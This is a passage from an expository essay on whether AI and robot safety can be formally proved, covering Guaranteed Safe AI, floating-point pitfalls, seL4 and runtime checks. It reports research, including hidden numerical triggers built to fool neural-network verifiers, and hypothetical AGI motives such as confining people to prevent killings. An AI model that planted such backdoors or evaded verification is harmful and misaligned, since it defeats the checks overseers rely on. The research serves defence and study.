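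Defining killing as an output requires deciding where the machine ends. Jilk draws the boundary where sensor readings become digital data and where digital commands are sent to the motors. Everything inside is computation, which is deterministic as long as the hardware works. With a wider boundary, a proof would also have to predict how motors, air and human bodies behave.

The specification is then a set of acceptable histories of sensor data and commands. For the hospital robot, it would have to exclude every command that kills, given what the camera has shown. There are about 10 to the power 740,000 possible greyscale images of 640 by 480 pixels at eight bits per pixel, so nobody can list the fatal combinations, and the specification has to be a general rule. Jilk points out that such a rule can describe the recent context and allow anything before it, and a program can still decide whether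 a given history fits. But limiting the specification to rules that a program can decide may exclude whole classes of harmless behaviour.

Jilk calls a rule consequence-independent if what the agent perceives after an action does not affect whether the action was acceptable. "Never move the arm faster than half a metre per second" is such a rule. The methods for verifying single decisions and closed loops suit this rule well, and the resulting proof about the signals is as reliable as the hardware.

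However, no set of signals corresponds to killing. The command to squeeze a tube is harmless if the tube is empty but may be fatal if it carries a patient's oxygen, and the camera image could be the same in both cases. A rule against touching tubes would prevent this death, but it would also prevent the robot from changing a drip. Jilk similarly points out that engineers verify microprocessors thoroughly, but this doesn't ensure that people will use them only to develop good AI.

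The same problem arises for an agent that acts only through a network connection. A programmer might prove that the agent sends only well-formed requests. But a series of such requests could trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database server, and a hospital's ventilators might depend on that server. To rule this out, the proof would have to cover every program the requests might reach.

### Proving good intentions

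Designers could instead try to prove that the machine never decides to kill. Jilk uses a deliberately absurd design to show that such a proof may guarantee little. One component of an agent receives all the sensor data and outputs "good" or "bad" to indicate what kind of action it has chosen. The specification requires it always to output "good", so the developers build a component that outputs "good" whatever it receives. The proof is then easy, and they have created what Jilk calls "an agent with provably good intentions". If x is the sensor data, h is this component and the agent's action is f(x, h(x)), the proof fixes the value of h(x) but places no limit on f, so the robot can still strike a patient.

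Michael Fisher, Louise Dennis and Matt Webster proposed a design of this general kind in 2013. A decision component handles beliefs, goals and actions as logical symbols, such as "person ahead" and "stop". Other parts of the machine turn sensor data into beliefs and decisions into movements. Like Jilk, they stress how hard it is to reason about consequences in the physical world, so they verify the decisions separately from their effects. They have working software that does this.

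For the hospital robot, the theorem might be that the decision component never chooses a plan if its beliefs imply that the plan will kill someone. If the robot still killed a patient, investigators would know that a belief was false or missing, or that another part had failed to carry out the plan. Engineers could then focus their tests on perception and movement. Jilk accepts that the approach can be useful for machines in narrow, regulated settings.

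Jilk objects that, for general intelligence, these designs make verification manageable by leaving out the hard part. Even a machine that reliably recognises humans and has the rule "never kill a human" needs a definition of killing. Its designers could list methods, weapons and poisons, but the list would never be complete. If killing someone brought the machine a reward, it would find a method that wasn't on the list. A broader rule, "do not be the cause of a human's death", depends on how "cause" is defined. When the robot delivers the mislabelled drug, for example, the designers have to decide whether the robot or the pharmacist caused the death.

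Better software may not solve this. Jilk quotes Miles Brundage's observation that the laws of war can depend on whether a building is a hospital or whether a woman is pregnant, and that neither people nor machines can always tell. Training can also make learned perception less reliable. If it rewards quick deliveries, the part that detects people may learn to report that a corridor is empty when someone is in it. The robot would then run into more people, even though the theorem about its decision component would still be true.

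### What a learned motive refers to

A brain-like machine may have no separate decision component with readable symbols. In Steven Byrnes's model of such a machine, a learned world-model generates thoughts and plans, and other learned functions, called Thought Assessors, score them. One assessor might estimate whether a plan involves anyone getting hurt. The programmers could train it on labelled videos, then make the machine reject any plan the assessor scores badly.

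Byrnes would like to prove that such a machine is definitely motivated to avoid hurting people, but thinks this is most likely impossible. A proof can take account of every number in an assessor, but what the assessor responds to depends on the world-model, which is unlabelled and keeps changing. Freezing the assessor doesn't help, just as freezing a network's last layer doesn't help if the earlier layers keep learning. The machine may also consider plans, such as introducing a new technology, that would make the world very unlike its training examples.

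Training on videos of other people raises a further problem, because a video in which Alice deceives Bob does not show the machine itself being deceptive. Byrnes would be pleased if an AGI disliked being deceptive itself, but would want it shut down at once if it disliked *people* being deceptive. Similarly, a machine averse to killing people itself might refrain, whereas one averse to killings by anyone might lock people up to prevent them. A proof about motives has to establish which kind of aversion the machine has.

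Byrnes considers two proof strategies but has little confidence in either. One is to define objects in three-dimensional space precisely, translate the machine's world-model into statements about them, and prove theorems about what the machine is trying to do. A human body would be one such object, and death would be a change in it. Byrnes doubts that such statements could express much of what people care about. Honesty, the efficiency of a solar cell and even daytime are hard to describe as arrangements of objects.

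The other strategy starts from a reference world-model that people can read, such as Cyc, a large database of common-sense knowledge. The prover would match its entries with parts of the machine's world-model. Byrnes expects many entries to match several parts loosely and some to match nothing. One hopeful sign is that programs can learn to translate between languages without translated examples, which suggests that pieces of two world-models with the same internal structure probably describe the same thing. But a proof needs more than a probable match, and a sufficiently flexible matching method can find a match for almost anything, as Sutter and colleagues found with algorithms in networks.

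Byrnes had associated the strategy based on objects with the alignment researcher John Wentworth, who studies "natural abstractions". Wentworth replied that these need not be localised objects. An abstraction is natural mainly because many parts of the world carry the same information. For example, light meter readings across a neighbourhood rise and fall together, and the hidden variable "daytime" explains why. Wentworth does hope to define natural abstractions precisely enough to prove what an AI is trying to do.

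The reply answers Byrnes's objection about daytime, and it may work for death too. Pulse, breathing and brain activity usually stop at about the same time, so many measurements carry the same information. But a patient on a ventilator can have a pulse without any brain activity. A proof that a machine never intends to kill needs a rule for deciding whether such a patient is dead, and the usual correlation between these signs doesn't provide one.

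Byrnes also asked about things that don't exist yet, such as emulated minds, which are computer simulations of people. An AGI might consider creating them, and somebody would have to decide whether deleting one counts as killing. Wentworth expects people to be able to understand an AI's new concepts, just as someone from a desert tribe can learn what snow is. The AI could then work out how people would value them. Byrnes responded that people meeting the idea for the first time would have to think it over, try analogies and examine their own feelings. A proof can't settle in advance whether deleting an emulated mind is killing if people haven't yet decided what they mean by "a human".

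### Guaranteed Safe AI

Even a machine that never intends to kill can do so by mistake. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of approaches that deal with the consequences directly. Nora Ammann, one of the 17 authors, defends the framework in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) and summarises its three parts:

- The world model describes how the AI's surroundings work, and predicts what would happen after a given output.
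- The safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable.
- The verifier checks that the AI's outputs meet the specification, according to the world model.

Let s be what is known about the present situation, a the proposed output, and W(s, a) the set of futures that the world model allows. Let K be the set of futures in which the AI kills someone. The verifier tries to prove that W(s, a) and K share no members. If it succeeds, and if the actual future is in W(s, a), the output kills nobody.

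As Ammann explains, the world model only has to be sound, which here means that it never excludes what really happens. It doesn't have to make exact predictions. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is sound if the temperature does stay below 50. A sound model can also leave some quantities open, without assigning them probabilities, so it doesn't need complete data about the starting conditions.

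For example, suppose the hospital robot moves at up to 2 metres per second, takes at most half a second to react, and then slows by at least 1 metre per second every second. It stops within 2.5 seconds, after travelling at most 3 metres. The only assumption about people is that nobody moves faster than 2 metres per second, so a person can cover at most 5 metres in that time. If the robot brakes whenever anyone comes within 8 metres, it will have stopped before anyone reaches it.

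If people sometimes sprint at 10 metres per second, this model is unsound. A sound one would require a distance of 28 metres, and the robot could hardly ever move in a busy hospital. The example also covers only deaths by collision. The specification would have to define K much more broadly to include the mislabelled drug, and the world model would have to describe pharmacists and the effects of drugs.

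The framework also allows weaker guarantees. Martinez Suñe points out that the specification can limit the probability of harm rather than require a failure rate of zero. But such a limit doesn't prove that the harm will never happen. If each robot provably has at most a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone on any day, 10,000 robots could still kill three or four people a year on average. Another option is to verify the AI for a limited period and then check it again. The period has to be long enough for the harm to appear. A slow poison, for example, may take weeks to kill.

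### Whether anyone can model the world

Andrew Dickson, the critic of formal verification who debated Omohundro, thinks that sound models of this kind are out of reach for the most serious threats. One of his objections is that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules. For example, before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used formal verification to check its landing software for internal faults, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. According to one analysis he cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so perfect software would leave the other 80%.

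In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Tegmark and Omohundro expected AI to make proofs about AGI feasible soon, and they wanted DNA synthesis machines to run only with a proof of safety. Dickson objects that predicting precisely how a new virus affects people would require simulating a whole body, with its estimated 36 trillion cells, for years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, very simple cell.

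Even a perfect simulation would need accurate data about the body's initial state. In 2024, researchers at Google finished mapping about one-millionth of a human brain, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes. At that rate, a map of the whole brain would take up 1.4 million petabytes. Dickson doesn't expect AGI to solve these problems in time, because human experts have already spent millions of hours on them and AGI would at first be only about as capable as those experts.

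Omohundro accepted most of Dickson's specific points but not the conclusion. He replied that current physics already has a complete formal theory of everything that happens in ordinary life, and that each branch of engineering has its own formal models and design rules. Another participant objected that nobody could work out from the fundamental theory alone how water freezes. In practice, engineers rely on measurements and overbuild their designs to suppress effects they can't model.

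Omohundro argues more convincingly that an invariant can replace a simulation. For example, a mass m on a spring of stiffness k obeys m·d²x/dt² = −kx. Its total energy, E = ½mv² + ½kx², never changes, so the mass can never be further than √(2E/k) from the centre.

A similar argument can rule out some ways of killing. A robot with a mass of 1 kilogram that never exceeds half a metre per second has at most 0.125 joules of kinetic energy, about an eighth of what an apple has after falling 1 metre. Its impact is very unlikely to kill anyone, wherever it goes and whatever it has learned. But the robot could knock over a candle and start a deadly fire, because the fire's energy doesn't come from the robot.

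One participant asked Omohundro whether he thought one could prove that a system like the human brain would always do something safe. He answered that his aim was to protect infrastructure from AI attacks, using software that has no security holes and hardware that doesn't leak secrets. He agreed that intelligent systems would probably be hard to predict in detail, but said that people can constrain them and prove that they stay within the constraints. Elsewhere, he recommends choosing "precise coarse safety criteria" and enforcing them between the AI and its actuators. Such a proof is about the system's outputs, and people still have to judge whether the criteria prevent deaths.

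### The dispute over DNA

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who develops a widely used software-testing tool, makes a related criticism in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. On this view, Guaranteed Safe AI only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world closely enough. For example, proving that a DNA sequence is safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since biologists don't yet know what much of the human body's genetic material does. Hatfield-Dodds would rather ask directly what could go wrong and why.

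Omohundro answered that he and Tegmark had meant for a biosafety board, not a machine, to decide which sequences are safe. The proof would establish only that the machine makes nothing outside the board's approved list. This is much easier to prove, because comparing a sequence with a list requires no biology. But if the board approves a dangerous sequence by mistake, the machine will make it, and the proof will still be correct.

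Ammann defends a more ambitious proof. To guarantee that a virus can't infect people, a verifier could model how each of its proteins interacts with each protein on the surface of human cells. If no combination lets the virus into a cell, it can't infect anyone. The verifier would need to model only a tiny patch of cell membrane, not a whole body. The check would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies, which Ammann accepts for the sake of caution. But the check covers only infection of humans, so a virus that destroyed a staple crop could pass it and still cause many deaths.

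In a comment on Ammann's essay, Hatfield-Dodds called it "risible" to claim that sound models can be precise enough to be useful, and said the whole programme is "vaporware" until someone demonstrates it. He also complained that its advocates cite closed, well-understood domains to argue that it is feasible, but cite the dangers of advanced AI to argue that it is important.

Ammann considers the framework suited only to domains that science understands well and that aren't chaotic, such as electrical grids and supply chains. It is a poor fit where the result depends on what individual people do, and Ammann doesn't consider it promising for chatbots. Many ways of killing someone do depend on what individual people do, as when a chatbot persuades a user to stop taking insulin.

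### The turn towards software

The largest attempt to build such a system has since changed direction. Dalrymple launched the Safeguarded AI programme at ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research. According to ARIA's *Funded projects* page, the programme's Technical Area 2 was meant to develop a general-purpose system, and ARIA cancelled it in "a strategic pivot". In an interview published by ARIA (2025), Dalrymple explained why the agency had stopped selecting a team for it.

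The part that develops tools has instead expanded from controlling physical systems to also verifying software and hardware. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page attributes the change to the rapid progress of frontier AI and names cybersecurity as the area where the tools should prove their value. It also mentions work with industrial partners on delivering more drugs on time. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis* envisages fleets of AI agents that produce formally verified work much faster than people can, but it still lists as a research question how to widen the range of systems that anyone can model formally.

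*Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2025) proposes having powerful neural networks write programs, along with proofs that the programs meet their specifications, and then running those programs instead of the networks. The networks succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, a programming language designed for verification, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. Tegmark's team is applying the method to the messaging app Signal. A proof might establish that such an app never sends an unencrypted message, but not that its messages never lead to someone's death.

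## From the verified model to the physical machine

A proof about a program's outputs applies to a formal model of the program, but a physical machine sends the messages or moves the arm. The philosopher James Fetzer argued in *Program Verification* (1988) that no proof about the model can guarantee how the machine will behave. Mathematicians can prove things about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but a running program is a physical process, and people know how physical processes behave only from experience, which never gives certainty. Fetzer concluded that a completely reliable method for guaranteeing what programs do is "not even a theoretical possibility".

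### The replies to Fetzer

Fetzer was attacking a claim by Tony Hoare, one of the founders of program verification. Hoare had written that anyone can in principle work out all the consequences of executing a program from its text, by deduction alone. The logician Jon Barwise repeated the quotation in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* in 1989, and a reader pointed out that it omitted Hoare's words "in any given environment". Those words make the claim depend on assumptions about the computer and the software around the program. Barwise answered that "environment" could mean either the physical surroundings or a mathematical model of them. If it means a model, such proofs are possible, but their usefulness depends on how well the model fits the machine.

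In a letter, *Editorial Process Verification* (1989), Mark Ardis and nine other researchers complained that Fetzer had attacked a straw man, because nobody in the field promised an absolute guarantee about hardware. Fetzer replied that he had described Hoare's own position. In *The Very Idea of Program Verification* (1989), the computer scientist John McCarthy wrote that the field's goal was to eliminate testing programs on individual cases. In *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* (2025), Paulson thinks Fetzer's argument works only against someone who would abandon testing altogether. McCarthy's goal came close to that, so at least one researcher held something like the view Fetzer attacked.

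A literal reading of Fetzer's claim is easy to refute. Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, considers a specification that is true by logic alone, such as "the robot strikes someone or it does not". Anyone can prove with certainty that a physical robot meets this specification, but it forbids nothing. If a specification excludes some physical event, the proof needs premises about the physical machine, and only experience can support those.

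Barwise accepted this but did not despair, because the same is true of all applied mathematics. Nobody can prove that a satellite will be in a certain place tomorrow, yet engineers predict orbits very accurately. The blogger egdaylight, who sides with Fetzer, says that one can prove a mathematical property of a model of a program but never of the program itself. Barwise would agree. He called the mistake of treating a model as the thing it models the "Fallacy of Identification". The remaining dispute is about how much a proof is worth when its premises are uncertain, and the answer depends on the premises.

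People can list the premises and test them one at a time. McCarthy's list of what can go wrong with a verified program includes a broken machine, an incorrect manual for it, a faulty compiler (the program that translates source code into machine instructions), a faulty verifier and a specification that isn't what the customer wanted. *Machine models under formal methods*, a message on a mailing list about system safety, describes how one toolmaker tests a model of a processor. For a given program, the model predicts a set of possible hardware events, such as wrong guesses about the next instruction. The toolmaker then records what the real chip does. A recorded event outside the predicted set refutes the model, but finding none doesn't prove the model correct.

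For a neural network that controls a robot, the premises form a chain:

| Step | What can go wrong | What people can prove |
|---|---|---|
| From real numbers to computer arithmetic | Rounding changes the result | A limit on the rounding error |
| From the network to a program | The code computes something else | That the code meets its specification |
| From source code to machine code | The compiler introduces a bug | That the machine code matches the source |
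| From machine code to chip | The design is wrong, or this copy is defective | That the circuit design matches the manual |
| From chip to surroundings | A sensor sticks or drifts | That the reading is right if enough sensors work |

If three sensors measure the same distance and at most one is faulty, the middle reading is at least as accurate as that of the least accurate working sensor. If the faulty reading is the highest or lowest, the middle one comes from a working sensor. If the faulty reading is in the middle, it lies between two readings from working sensors. This proof no longer applies if one cause makes several sensors faulty at once. In 2009, ice crystals blocked the airspeed probes of Air France Flight 447, and the aircraft crashed after its crew lost control.

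### Two answers to one sum

The network proofs described so far mostly treat weights and signals as real numbers, which can have unlimited digits. Computers usually store them as floating-point numbers, which resemble scientific notation with a fixed number of digits. Single precision keeps 24 binary digits and double precision keeps 53.

In single precision, the next number after 2²⁴ (16,777,216) is 16,777,218. Adding 1 to 2²⁴ gives a result halfway between the two, which the computer rounds back down to 2²⁴. Therefore

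2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ = 0 in single precision, and 1 in double precision.

The order of operations also matters. If the computer first subtracts 2²⁴ from 2²⁴ and then adds 1, the answer is 1 in both exact and single-precision arithmetic. Double precision has the same problem with 2⁵³.

A network can contain this sum. Let

d = 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ and y = ReLU(1 − d)

and suppose y must never exceed 0.25. With real numbers, d is 1 and y is always 0, so a verifier can correctly prove that the network is safe. A single-precision chip that adds from left to right gets d = 0 and outputs 1 every time.

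In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) used such sums to build networks that fool verifiers. They call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds hold for the network computed in exact real-number arithmetic, and practically sound if they also hold for whatever the deployed network computes. In a handwritten-digit classifier with 98.11% accuracy, they hid a trigger that lowers accuracy to 0.11% when it fires. The trigger responds to the precision of the arithmetic or the order in which the computer adds, not to a special image.

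One trigger adds 512 ones, then 2²⁴, then −2²⁴. Adding them in that order gives 512. A computer that starts with 2²⁴ and then adds the ones one at a time loses each of them to rounding and gets 0.

The researchers ran the order-sensitive networks in eight deployment settings, combining two software libraries (PyTorch and Flux), ordinary and graphics processors, and batches of one or ten images. They also ran eight verifiers on the networks, in ten set-ups: MIPVerify, MN-BaB, GCP-CROWN, DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ, RefineZono, and three versions of β-CROWN, which is part of the tool that won the 2026 verification competition. Each set-up was tested on 100 images and passed only if it certified none.

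| Hidden trigger | Settings in which it fired | Set-ups that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 1 of 2 | 10 of 10 |
| Order, easy to detect | 5 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
| Order, harder | 1 of 8 | 6 of 10 |
| Order, hardest | 0 of 8 | 10 of 10 |

The set-ups failed 26 of the 40 tests. Small changes in deployment can also matter. With the easy trigger and PyTorch on a graphics processor, the network failed on almost every image when it processed them one at a time, but worked normally when it processed ten at once.

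Someone has to plant these triggers deliberately, and the hardest one never fired in any setting tried. Szász and colleagues still count it as a failure of the verifiers, because nobody can list every order of operations that a complicated system might use. They also cite a separate demonstration that, even in a network without planted triggers, changing the order of operations is enough to create inputs that the network misclassifies.

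Szász and colleagues prove that adding the numbers from largest to smallest doesn't always give the lowest result, and they suspect that finding the order that does is NP-hard. They expect that verifiers will need strong assumptions about the deployment to be sound in practice, such as a fixed order of operations that the verifier copies exactly. They also mention fixed-point arithmetic, whose rounding error is easier to limit.

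A looser bound avoids the search for the worst order. By a standard result in numerical analysis, when a single-precision computer adds n numbers in any order, rounding to the nearest value each time, the error is at most

(n − 1) · 2⁻²⁴ · (the sum of their sizes)

For 1,000 numbers whose sizes add up to 40, the limit is about 0.002, so a verifier could widen its bounds by this amount without weakening its results much. For the sum with 2²⁴, the limit is about 4, so a verifier using it would have to allow for d = 0 and would not certify the network. However, the verifier has to widen its bounds at every layer, and the formula doesn't apply when a library replaces plain addition with a faster indirect method, as some do for image networks.

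Rounding errors can also build up over time. In 1991 a Patriot air-defence battery in Saudi Arabia counted time in tenths of a second, and its 24-digit binary value for 0.1 was too small by about a ten-millionth. After 100 hours, its clock was wrong by a third of a second, in which time an incoming Scud missile travelled more than 500 metres. The battery failed to intercept it, and 28 soldiers died. Each tick was accurate enough, but the total error grew with running time, so a proof that the clock would stay accurate enough would have needed a premise about how long the battery could run between restarts.

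### Who decides a borderline case

Rounding also causes trouble when two verifiers disagree. Suppose outputs above 0.25 are forbidden. One tool reports that it has proved the network safe, and another submits a counterexample, an input for which the output is 0.24995. Earlier editions of the VNN-COMP competition accepted counterexamples that fell short of violating the specification by a small tolerance. Under that rule, both tools could be right. As Ladner and colleagues explain, the tolerance changes the problem, because a network can meet the original limit and violate the relaxed one.

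In 2026 the organisers changed the rule. The submitted input must now lie exactly within the permitted region, with no tolerance. The organisers run the network on it with fixed versions of the software, on an ordinary processor, and compare the result with the original limit:

- If the output really violates the specification, the counterexample is correct, and any tool that reported a proof loses points.
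- If the output misses by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted the input still gets full points, but its answer can't be used against a tool that reported a proof.

The second provision exists because a mathematically valid counterexample may narrowly fail the check when different software adds the numbers in a different order. Ladner and colleagues concede that their own reference run is also a rounded calculation, and they conclude that no check of this kind can settle borderline cases independently of the implementation. Fixing the software versions lets anyone reproduce the result, but another version might reverse it.

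A proof about a robot has to hold for the implementation that runs on the robot's own computer. The designer can avoid most borderline cases by proving a stricter limit than necessary. For example, suppose the output must stay below 0.25. If the verifier proves that the real-number output never exceeds 0.24, and rounding on the robot's computer can add at most 0.002, the robot's output stays below the required limit.

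### Verifying the code that runs the network

One can verify the program itself instead of adding a margin. Ordinary software verifiers analyze the exact floating-point operations in a C program. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) tested eight of these verifiers on 912 programs, which ranged from single mathematical functions to whole networks with up to 170,000 parameters. They knew the right answer for most of the programs because they had built them to be safe or unsafe, or had tried every input.

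Some networks use SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), in place of functions that take longer to compute. With real numbers, its output never decreases as x grows. In single precision, however, SoftSign(15) is 0.9375, while SoftSign(15.00000286) is 0.93749994. A proof that assumes the output never decreases is therefore wrong about the code, though only by a tiny amount.

On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11% of the programs, a wrong one on 3%, and no verdict on the rest. Roughly one verdict in five was wrong, which is far too many for tools meant to provide certainty. The tools could not reliably check more than one layer at a time, and giving them the full code of mathematical functions such as tanh hardly helped. The largest network was about 800 times smaller than VGG16, the image classifier that real-number verifiers handled in the 2026 competition.

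Manino and colleagues also translated networks from an earlier VNN-COMP into C and reran the counterexamples that real-number verifiers had found. For two of 208 unsafe properties, none of the known counterexamples still violated the property. So the code and the real-number model do give different results in practice, though rarely in this sample. The tools may improve quickly when developers have a benchmark to work with, since most improved dramatically within a year of this one's first release in 2023.

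### Compilers and chips

Even correct source code can become an incorrect program, because compilers have bugs. There are two ways to guard against this. One is to prove the compiler correct. Most of the C compiler CompCert has been proved correct, and Paulson describes a search for compiler bugs that found errors in CompCert only in its unverified parts. The other is to use an ordinary compiler and then prove that the resulting machine code matches the source.

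Chips can have design errors too. In 1994 users discovered that Intel's Pentium processor sometimes divided wrongly, because a table inside it lacked five entries. It calculated 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727 as 1.33374 instead of 1.33382. Chip designers now routinely use formal proof to check arithmetic circuits, and by 2023 a computer could verify a complete double-precision divider in seven and a half hours. Designers still depend heavily on simulation to check a whole processor, because the number of possible states grows too fast for formal proof.

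Barwise reports that William Bevier, Michael Smith and William Young, three of Fetzer's critics, wanted to extend proof down to individual logic gates. They granted that a physical gate doesn't always behave like its mathematical counterpart, but thought the remaining gap too small for Fetzer's objection to matter. Later projects have each verified several layers of a system. The German project Verisoft, for example, set out to verify hardware, a compiler, an operating system and applications, and to prove that they fit together.

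### The best case: seL4

The best-known verified program in practical use is seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls access to memory and the processor. Klein and colleagues (2009) proved that its code behaves exactly as a mathematical specification requires. *seL4*, a later account in *Communications of the ACM*, gives the kernel's size as 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembler. According to the seL4 website, the theorem rules out whole classes of common errors, such as writing past the end of a block of memory.

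According to Justin Lin, who has published notes on the 2009 paper, writing the C code took 2.2 person-years and verifying it took about 11. The proof has around 200,000 lines, or 23 for each line of C. About 80% of the effort went into showing that every operation preserves the kernel's invariants. These invariants are much more complicated than the lift's, but they serve the same purpose.

The original seL4 proof assumed that the compiler, the assembler code, the start-up code, the management of caches (small, fast memories in the processor) and the hardware were all correct. On some types of processor, researchers have since removed one of the largest assumptions, that the compiler is correct, by using an automatic tool to prove that the machine code matches the C code. This is why the seL4 project describes its proofs as going "down to the binary code". seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*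 lists the remaining assumptions, including the correctness of the hardware and of the assembler and start-up code, which people have reviewed by hand.

June Andronick warns in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?* that "verified" does not imply "zero bugs", because every proof has assumptions and a scope. Gerwin Klein told Paulson that the developers still test the parts that the proof assumes, unverified versions of the kernel, and speed. They also test verified code to check that the specification describes what they intended.

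The developers also proved that the kernel prevents one program from learning another's secrets through anything the kernel stores, but the proof doesn't cover secrets that leak through timing. If two programs share a cache, the first can read data that pushes some of the second program's data out. The second program's next read of that data then takes longer, and it can measure the delay. By choosing what to read, the first program can send a message without writing to memory that the second can read. At 1,000 bits per second, a 256-bit key would leak in about a quarter of a second.

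In 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre, a group of attacks that exploit such delays. To save time, a processor predicts which instructions come next and runs them in advance. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the results, but traces remain in the cache, where an attacker can recover them by timing. The official description of a processor's instructions does not cover these traces, so a formal model based on it leaves them out. A theorem about that model can therefore be correct even though the chip leaks the key.

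### Processors that miscalculate

Verifying a chip's design does not rule out defects in individual chips. Some processors give wrong results without warning, which engineers call silent data corruption. In 2021 Harish Dixit and colleagues at Facebook described a processor core that calculated the whole-number part of 1.1 to the power 53 as 0 instead of 156, though it got other powers right. The software used the wrong value as a file size, so it treated files as empty and lost their data.

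Operators of large computing fleets have measured how common such processors are:

- In 2021 Peter Hochschild and colleagues at Google reported a few faulty cores for every several thousand machines.
- In 2023 researchers at Alibaba reported tests of more than a million processors, in which 3.61 per 10,000 produced silent errors.
- In 2024 Meta reported that silent errors had caused six of the 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training its language model Llama 3 on 16,384 graphics processors.

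Meta's figures amount to about one interruption per 400 years of running time on a single processor. The true error rate is probably higher, because unnoticed errors aren't counted. Even one in 400 a year is 2,500 times the one-in-a-million chance assumed for each of the lift's premises. Most errors would not cause the forbidden action, but a proof that assumes correct arithmetic does not identify which ones would.

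A single wrong bit can break an invariant. A rule that keeps a weight between −1 and 1 may work only if nothing but learning changes the weight. In single precision, flipping the highest bit of the exponent turns a weight of 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸.

Some checks catch such errors. If a layer multiplies its inputs by a table of weights, the designer can add a row containing the sum of each column. The output from that row must equal the sum of the other outputs, and any single wrong output breaks the equality. The check has to allow a small difference for rounding, so it misses errors below that size. A designer can also run the calculation on two processors and compare the results. Repeating it on the same processor may not help. Hochschild and colleagues found a core that encrypted data wrongly and then decrypted it with the matching mistake, so the data looked correct until another machine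 tried to read it.

### Hardware that works like a brain

Brain-like hardware doesn't necessarily make these problems worse. IBM's TrueNorth chip, presented in 2014, has a million artificial neurons that communicate in brief pulses, but its circuits are digital. Its designers made it match a software simulator pulse for pulse. The simulator therefore serves as a formal model of the chip, which is a finite machine like other digital hardware.

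Analogue chips represent numbers as physical quantities instead of digits. Many use memristors, devices whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through them. The chip stores each weight as a conductance (how easily current flows) and applies each input as a voltage. By Ohm's law, the current through a device is its voltage times its conductance. The currents add up where the wires meet, so the chip computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … in one step and with little energy. The chip doesn't round the result, but the devices all differ slightly from one another.

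A verifier can represent such a chip by giving every weight a range. If 1,000 weights of 0.1 each have an error of up to 5%, and no input exceeds 1, the output can be wrong by up to 5. If the weight errors are randomly positive or negative, the output will typically be wrong by less than 0.2, but a proof has to allow for the full 5.

The 5% limit is itself doubtful. If device errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1%, about 57 devices in 100 million will exceed the limit. Manufacturers can measure each device and adjust it until it falls within the limit, which makes the premise true at that moment, barring measurement error.

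The conductance of the devices then drifts. In phase-change memory, one common type, the conductance after t seconds is roughly its value at one second multiplied by t^(−ν), where ν varies from device to device. After a year, a device with a ν of 0.03 keeps 60% of its conductance, and one with a ν of 0.07 keeps only 30%. Many designs store a weight as the difference between the conductances of two devices, so that it can be negative. If these two devices both start at 1, the weight they store changes from 0 to 0.3 in a year without any learning.

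Researchers have improved average performance. In 2020 Vinay Joshi and colleagues stored the 361,722 weights of an image classifier in phase-change memory, and its accuracy stayed above 93.5% for a day. In 2024 Wenhao Song and colleagues described storing one number in several memristors, each correcting the error left by the one before. Other researchers have worked on guarantees. In 2020 Tsui-Wei Weng and colleagues adapted the usual method of computing bounds to networks whose weights may be off by a given amount. The limit that Ugare and colleagues derived for changes in a last layer would also apply, because it holds whether learning or drift has changed the weights. All these guarantees require a true limit on the device error, which has to come from measurements repeated as the chip ages.

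Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, proposed in 2022 that the devices need not be alike. In what he calls mortal computation, each piece of hardware learns to use its own peculiarities. Its learned weights are useless on any other device, so the program is lost when the hardware fails. But manufacturers could then build cheap, imprecise chips that run very large networks on a few watts.

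Every proof about a trained network has so far assumed that the prover has every weight, and here the prover doesn't. Hinton's suggested learning method works even if nobody knows exactly what the hardware computes. Backpropagation, the usual method, needs an accurate model of that computation, and so does a proof. A new device can learn to imitate the old one's answers, but only approximately, so a guarantee for one device would carry over to the other only with a proved limit on the difference.

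The remaining option is a model that leaves out the learned part. An amplifier can't normally deliver more than its supply voltage. If it drives a motor whose speed depends on the amplifier's output voltage, and the motor turns too slowly to hurt anyone even at the maximum, the robot's speed is safe whatever the device has learned and however its parts have drifted. The proof needs only a few premises about the amplifier and the motor, which engineers can check by measurement. But it can't show that the robot will obey a rule such as "never swing the arm while someone stands in the way", because that depends on what the device has learned to recognise.

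## Proving a smaller part and testing the rest

An amplifier that can't exceed its supply voltage limits a robot's speed, whatever the robot has learned. Designers can build a similar limit in software. Without proving anything about the network, they put a runtime check between it and the motors. This separate component examines each proposed action and blocks any that the specification forbids. The check may need only a few lines of code, so people can prove things about it much as they did for the lift.

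### A car that keeps room to brake

Suppose a network drives a car along a straight road and must never hit a stationary obstacle ahead. By the formula v²/(2b) from Teuber and colleagues' example, a car at 20 metres per second that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop. The check measures the car's speed and the gap to the obstacle. It allows any action that leaves a gap at least as long as the stopping distance, and otherwise brakes.

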